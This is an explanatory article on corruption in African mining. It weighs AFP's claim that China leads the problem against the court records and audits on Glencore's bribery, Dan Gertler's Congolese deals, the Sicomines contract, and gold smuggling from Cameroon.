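Chinese companies produce most of Congo's copper and at least half of its cobalt, and corruption has cost several African states a good deal of mineral income. AFP linked the two in a dispatch carried by eNCA, describing a corrupt mining industry through which foreign powers, led by China, reap Africa's riches. The court records don't match that description well. A Swiss company committed the bribery that prosecutors have proved in most detail, and the businessman whose Congolese deals the US government calls corrupt is Israeli. The main Chinese case is a secretive contract on poor terms, and no court has ruled on whether it involved bribery.

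### How a country loses the money

A government can lose mineral income at every step from the licence to the port.

- An official or a state company sells a deposit for much less than it is worth, usually without an auction, and the buyer resells it at the market price.
- A company that wants a favour hires an agent and pays him far more than his work is worth. The agent passes part of the fee to an official, and the company's books show only a consultant's bill.
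- A government hands over a deposit in return for roads and hospitals. Neither side states a cash price, so outsiders struggle to tell whether the roads are worth the ore, and the builder can inflate their cost.
- An exporter understates the weight, grade or price of a shipment and so pays less royalty and tax.
- A smuggler takes the metal out without declaring it at all. Gold suits this best, because a one-kilogram bar is smaller than a phone and sold for more than $60,000 in 2023.

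Congolese law reserves mining subcontracts for firms that Congolese citizens control. *DR Congo uncovers $20B in payments to ineligible mining suppliers* (Nyanguila, 2026) reported that firms that did not qualify had received $20 billion. The money came from 14 mining groups between 2020 and 2025, according to The Rio Times' *Congo Flags US$20B Paid to Ineligible Firms* (2026). The $20 billion is business that eligible firms could have competed for, but it is not a measure of theft, because ineligible suppliers may have done honest work at a fair price.

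### Glencore's guilty pleas

In May 2022 Glencore, a mining and trading company based in Switzerland, pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to bribe foreign officials. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Glencore Entered Guilty Pleas to Foreign Bribery and Market Manipulation Schemes*, the company admitted paying agents over $100 million in the course of more than a decade, intending them to use a significant part of it as bribes in seven countries. It hid the payments behind sham consulting agreements and inflated invoices. A U.S. prosecutor said that the bribes had won oil contracts, kept government auditors away and made lawsuits disappear, and that top executives had approved them.

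About $27.5 million of this went to third parties in Congo. Another $79.6 million concerned business with state companies in Nigeria, Cameroon, Ivory Coast and Equatorial Guinea. Nigeria accounted for more than $52 million of that, leaving less than $28 million for the other three. The BBC's *Mining giant pleads guilty to UK bribery charges* reported that Glencore's British subsidiary pleaded guilty the same day to related charges, covering more than $25 million in bribes for access to oil in five African countries, including Cameroon. Cameroon's part in the scandal therefore concerned oil, not rare earths or cobalt.

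The American penalty against Glencore for bribery was about $700 million. The $1.1 billion reported in many headlines also includes penalties for manipulating fuel prices at American ports. Congo had to make its own claim, and in December 2022 Glencore agreed to pay the country $180 million.

Glencore's pleas probably left out the most important Congolese deals. IPIS (2022), the Belgian research group, noted soon afterwards that the company's admissions on Congo concerned only small cases. In August 2024 Swiss prosecutors fined Glencore 2 million francs and ordered it to pay $150 million for failing to stop a business partner from bribing a Congolese official. The case concerned the partner's 2011 purchase of the state's stakes in two mining companies.

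### Dan Gertler's deals and royalties

Dan Gertler, an Israeli businessman, built his mining interests in Congo through his friendship with Joseph Kabila, president from 2001 to 2019. The US Treasury placed sanctions on him in 2017, saying he had made his fortune through "opaque and corrupt mining and oil deals". It cited an estimate that Congo lost over $1.36 billion between 2010 and 2012 by selling mining assets too cheaply to offshore companies linked to him. Gertler denies wrongdoing, and no court has convicted him.

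The estimate comes from the Africa Progress Panel, which the former UN secretary-general Kofi Annan chaired. The panel compared the sale prices in five deals with outside valuations and found that, on average, the state had received about a sixth of what the assets were worth. Valuing an undeveloped deposit in a risky country involves a lot of guesswork, so the true loss could be much higher or lower, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by guesswork alone.

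Western money helped to finance bribery in Congo. In 2016 the New York hedge fund Och-Ziff agreed to pay $412 million to settle American charges over bribes in Africa, many of them in Congo. Britain's Serious Fraud Office spent ten years investigating the mining company ENRC, whose African purchases included mines in Congo, and closed the investigation in 2023 without bringing charges. ENRC had always denied the allegations and had sued the office. RAID's *The ENRC corruption saga is over* (2026) reported in September that ENRC and the office had reached a legal settlement, and argued that the settlement should not be allowed to rewrite the history of the case.

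Gertler still receives royalties from two of Glencore's Congolese mines. Glencore settled with him in 2018 and began paying him in euros to avoid breaching American sanctions, according to SMM's *Dan Gertler's royalty claims are holding up a $9 billion Western bid* (2026). The bidder, Orion CMC, is an investment venture that the US government helped to set up. It agreed in February 2026 to buy 40% of Glencore's majority holdings in the two operations, and the deal was nearly complete by late October, according to MiningMX's *US-backed group nears completion of Glencore Congo mine deal* (2026).

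Washington therefore has a reason to ease its sanctions on Gertler. Just Security's *U.S. Sanctions Removal on Mining Magnate Would Set Back Peace and Investment* reported that the Trump administration was strongly considering a licence that would in effect lift the sanctions, which date from Trump's first term. Jim Wormington of Human Rights Watch warned in June, in an article that allAfrica carried, that easing them would weaken American anti-corruption sanctions everywhere. A week earlier, a US government lender had added $900 million to the $600 million it had already put into Orion. American officials present such investments as a better alternative to Chinese ones, but that would be harder to argue if the investments required a favour to Gertler.

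### Who owns Congo's mines

China clearly leads in ownership, as Congo's four largest mines all have Chinese owners or part-owners. Congo exported 3.4 million tonnes of copper in 2025, according to mines ministry figures in *Congo copper exports up 10% last year as boom extends*, a Bloomberg report by Clowes and Zabasajja.

| Mine | Copper in 2025, tonnes | Main owners |
|---|---|---|
| Tenke Fungurume | 519,000 | CMOC (China), Gécamines (Congolese state) |
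| Kamoa-Kakula | 400,000 | Ivanhoe (Canada), Zijin (China), Congolese state |
| Sicomines | 230,000 | Chinese companies 68%, Congolese state companies 32% |
| Kisanfu | 228,000 | CMOC and CATL (both China) |

CMOC's two mines produced the equivalent of 22% of the country's copper exports. IISD's *Country Profile Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) gives a much lower combined figure, 315,000 tonnes, but the ministry's figure is easier to reconcile with the national total.

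Estimates for cobalt vary more. Chinese companies control two-thirds of Congo's cobalt, according to a Benchmark Mineral Intelligence analysis summarised in MiningSee's *China's dominance in DR Congo's cobalt market complicates U.S. efforts*. The Deep Dive's *China Has Quietly Spent $57 Billion to Control the World's Critical Minerals* puts Chinese-controlled companies' share of cobalt exports at about 51%, drawing on the American research group AidData. The figures may cover different years, and a company's share of exports can differ from its share of mine output.

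A mine's ownership shows who takes the profits and who answers for conditions there, but not how the owner got the licence or whether it paid its taxes. *Tenke Fungurume Copper-Cobalt Mine* (Zimmerman and Walsh, 2025) records that CMOC, a Chinese company, bought control of the mine from an American company, Freeport-McMoRan, in 2016. The mine came under Chinese control because its American owner decided to leave, which did not require any Congolese official to sell the deposit cheaply.

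Western companies may dominate the court records partly because their governments looked harder for corruption, so having few convictions doesn't clear Chinese companies. American and British prosecutors can pursue firms that raise money or do business in their countries, which includes Glencore but few of the Chinese mine owners. China has banned its companies from bribing foreign officials since 2011 but has hardly enforced the ban.

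### The Sicomines contract

Congo signed its largest barter deal with Chinese companies in 2007 and 2008, when its entire annual budget was $2.7 billion. Zimmerman (2025), in *Sicomines Copper-Cobalt Mine*, explains how it was meant to work:

1. Congo gives two mining licences near Kolwezi to Sicomines, a joint venture in which the Chinese side holds 68%.
2. The Export-Import Bank of China lends money to build the mine and, separately, to build roads, hospitals and other public works.
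3. Sicomines sells its copper and cobalt and uses all of its profits to repay the loans.
4. The shareholders take dividends only after that.

The original package was $3 billion for the mine and $6 billion for public works. The International Monetary Fund objected because Congo was guaranteeing the loans while asking other creditors to forgive its debts, and in 2009 the parties cut the money for public works to $3 billion. In 2012 the bank stopped paying out after Congo refused its demands for more security. It returned the next year, and the mine reached commercial production in November 2015.

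The most suspicious change was an amendment that President Kabila agreed to in July 2017, reportedly without the knowledge of his mines ministry. It exempted Sicomines from taxes and customs duties and let the shareholders take 35% of the profits before the company had repaid its loans, which slowed funding for public works. The public learned of the amendment only in 2021, through a review of contracts by the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which publishes what companies pay and governments receive.

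Auditors and campaigners have also asked what happened to the money for public works. The Carter Center, an American non-profit, found in 2017 that the consortium could not account for $685 million of about $1.16 billion, according to Mining Focus Africa's *Uncertainties Remain With Renegotiated Chinese Mining Deal in DRC*. Congo's state auditor reported in 2023 that only $822 million of the promised $3 billion had been spent, according to Engineering News' *Chinese companies to invest up to $7bn in Congo mining infrastructure*. AFREWATCH's *Réalisation des infrastructures Sicomines* (2025) lists projects that were unauthorised, overfunded or overbilled. Money that is unaccounted for may have been stolen, so it calls for a different remedy from promised money that was never spent.

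In 2021 The Sentry, an American group that investigates corruption, used leaked bank records to report that millions of dollars had passed from Chinese companies in the Sicomines project, through a middleman's firm, to Kabila's relatives and associates. If a court confirmed this, the case would be comparable to Glencore's.

### What Congo won back

After the 2023 audit the state auditor demanded $20 billion for public works, and President Félix Tshisekedi wanted to raise Congo's stake from 32% to 70%. The amendment of March 2024 gave them much less. The Chinese side keeps its 68% but pays a royalty of 1.2% on sales. Public works receive $324 million a year until 2040 if copper costs at least $8,000 a tonne. The payment rises by 30% if copper reaches $12,000, and falls to zero if the price drops to $5,200. Together with $300 million of new borrowing, this comes to $5.8 billion, or up to $7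 billion including earlier money.

The formula that sets Sicomines' funding for public works leaves the Congolese state with much of the risk of a low copper price. By a rough calculation, the company's 2025 copper output would sell for about $2.8 billion at $12,000 a tonne. Congo would get $421 million for public works, or 15% of that, and about $33 million in royalties. At $5,200 a tonne, the copper would still sell for $1.2 billion, but the money for public works would stop when the government's income from other mines was also falling.

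Jules Alingete, then head of the state auditor, called the result "a win-win deal". Ernest Mpararo of the Congolese Anti-Corruption League called it a step forward but pointed out that Sicomines still paid no taxes. EITI's *Sicomines* credits public disclosure with helping to win the extra money. EITI has an interest in saying so, but its work did reveal the secret amendment. EITI also expects Sicomines to repay its loans by 2028, after which the parties are to renegotiate their shares.

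In March 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) announced that the Congolese government had appointed it to advise on a full audit of the Sicomines mining project. The audit covers 2008 to 2024 and could lead to another renegotiation, according to Mining Focus Africa's *DRC Launches Audit of $9 Billion Sicomines Mining Project, Appoints Mayer Brown*.

### The Chinese side's account

China's embassy in Kinshasa rejected the 2023 audit as prejudiced and inconsistent with the facts. According to Norvan Reports' *DRC Strikes New $7 Billion Mine Road Financing Deal With China*, Sicomines said after the renegotiation that the new money would go mainly to national roads, but it gave no timetable. The embassy and Sicomines did not explain the 2017 amendment in these statements.

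The history of the loan supports a partial defence, because it explains some of the missing roads without any theft. Chinese lenders took on a project in a country just out of a war and put up all the credit for the mine. They halved the money for public works because the International Monetary Fund had objected, and the bank paused in 2012 after an ordinary dispute over security.

Chinese businesspeople also feel exposed to governments that change the terms after a mine is built. In Caixin Global's *How Resource Nationalism Is Redrawing the Global Mineral Playbook* (2026), Cheng Jun, a partner at the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, says that resource-rich countries want to protect local interests and gain a larger share of the returns. The article cites Ganfeng, a Chinese lithium producer that lost nine concessions when Mexico nationalised its lithium. The complaint about changed terms is reasonable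 if a contract was signed openly and at a fair price, but weaker if the partner country's mines ministry had not seen the terms.

### Cameroon's missing gold

Official figures for Cameroon's gold contradict each other. The country reported producing 953 kg in 2023, according to Africanews' *Cameroon uncovers more than 200 illegal gold mines mostly foreign owned* (2026). Its customs service recorded exports of 22.3 kg, while importing countries recorded 15.2 tonnes of Cameroonian gold, according to EITI data cited in Afronomicslaw's *Sovereign Debt News Update No. 161*. The importers' figure is almost 700 times the customs figure and 16 times Cameroon's declared output. At 2023 prices, the 15.2 tonnes were worth about $950 million.

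Most of this gold went to the United Arab Emirates. The gap dates back to at least 2017, when Cameroon declared 4 kg of gold exports to the Emirates and Emirati records showed 10.9 tonnes, according to an Interpol study cited by African Mining Market. Smugglers mainly send the gold by air, on commercial flights or private aircraft. Some of it may not be Cameroonian, because traders bring gold in from neighbouring countries and export it as Cameroon's, according to Africa Sustainability Matters' *Cameroon plans closure of non-compliant Gold sites*. The importers' figure therefore probably overstates Cameroon's loss, and the state loses only the tax and royalties on the gold.

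Cameroon's mines ministry began searching for illegal gold companies in January 2026 and had found roughly 200 by May. More than 95% were foreign, and Chinese nationals ran many of them, according to the ministry's list. The ministry at first ordered the companies to stop without mentioning sanctions, according to Arab News' *Nearly 200 illegal gold mining firms uncovered in Cameroon*, but prosecutions followed.

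AFP's description comes closest to Cameroon here, but these are small private operators, and the Chinese state has no known part in them. Local officials could hardly have failed to notice 200 companies digging up two regions with machinery for years. Those who did nothing may have been afraid, short of staff or taking bribes, and the ministry's findings do not show which.

On 4 April the ministry announced rules that require companies to meet minimum monthly output targets and pay an environmental bond of more than $112,000 before they can resume work, according to Eurasia Review's *Cameroon Cracks Down On Illegal Chinese Gold Mining*. The targets make it harder for companies to greatly underreport what they mine.

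When critics raised the gap in exports, the ministry replied that it was responsible only for mining policy and pointed to SONAMINES, the state mining company, according to Mimi Mefo Info. EITI (2024), in its assessment of Cameroon, found that the country had fully met ten of its requirements, mostly met twelve and partly met eight. It praised the national oil company for publishing its audited accounts for the first time and noted that SONAMINES had yet to disclose as much. EITI has also recommended that customs and SONAMINES trace all formal production together, so that their figures could at least be compared.

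### Bribery in the towns near mines

*Mining and local corruption in Africa* (2017), by Knutsen, Kotsadam and colleagues, tested whether opening a mine makes everyday bribery more common. The researchers matched 92,762 respondents to the Afrobarometer opinion survey, from 33 countries, with the locations of 496 industrial mines. Respondents reported how often they had paid a bribe to avoid problems with the police, and the researchers scored the answers from 0 (never) to 3 (often).

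Companies may choose to mine where officials are more honest, which would distort a simple comparison of mining and non-mining areas. Knutsen and colleagues therefore also looked at people living within 50 km of mines that had not opened yet. Compared with people in areas without mines, these people scored 0.050 lower, and people near working mines scored 0.024 higher. The difference between the two groups, 0.074, is the estimated effect of opening a mine, or about a third of the average score. The researchers got a similar result, 0.088, when they compared the same areas before and after a mine opened.

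The evidence on other kinds of corruption is weaker. Bribes for permits rose by less, and chance could explain the increase. People near new mines did not see the police as more corrupt, even though they reported bribing them more often.

Police already in an area apparently took more bribes once a mine brought in money, though mines did not seem to attract more officers. Economic growth elsewhere did not lead to more bribery, so something about mining itself probably matters, perhaps because profits are high or because a mine can't move. The researchers estimated from population data that mines opened since 2001 had led an extra 700,000 Africans a year to bribe the police.

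The study does not cover Congo, Angola or artisanal mines, and only about 1,300 of the people surveyed lived near a mine that had yet to open. It also does not measure bribes that mine owners pay. The foreign owners in the sample were mainly Canadian, Australian or British, so it can't show whether Chinese mines are worse. In 2018 Isaksson and Kotsadam found more local bribery around Chinese aid projects in Africa, and no such pattern around World Bank projects, but findings about aid projects such as roads and clinics may not apply to mines.

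### Foreign buyers or domestic rulers?

One argument for mainly blaming foreigners is that African officials could not have sold deposits cheaply without rich buyers, offshore companies and foreign banks. Glencore executives in Europe approved bribes, and traders in Dubai bought gold that had never passed through Cameroon's customs. The money also tends to end up abroad, where African prosecutors can't easily reach it.

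The argument for blaming domestic rulers is that they had the power to refuse these deals. Kabila's government sold the assets to Gertler's companies, and Kabila agreed to the 2017 Sicomines amendment. When Tshisekedi's government audited the contract and threatened to change it, the Chinese partners offered more money, so better terms had probably been available for years. Foreign companies also did not direct the police officers in the Afrobarometer survey.

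The two explanations are compatible, since bribery requires both a payer and a recipient, and Leo blamed both sides in his speeches in Bamenda and Luanda. In front of Cameroon's president, Paul Biya, he spoke only of domestic corruption and said that the law should protect people from "the whims of the rich and powerful". Biya's government denies accusations of corruption, according to Reuters' *Pope, attacked again by Trump, tells Cameroon 'rich and powerful' threaten peace* (2026). AFP's report includes only Leo's criticism of foreign involvement.

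Reuters' *Congo plans centralised mining investment agency under US deal, sources say* (2026) reported in September that Congo is planning a single agency for large mining investments as part of its partnership with Washington. Investors would have fewer offices to visit, which could reduce small bribes. But Gertler owed his deals to his ties with a president, and a president agreed to the secret Sicomines amendment. An agency that answers to the president would not prevent another deal of that kind unless it had to publish the contracts, the prices and the names of the companies' real owners.
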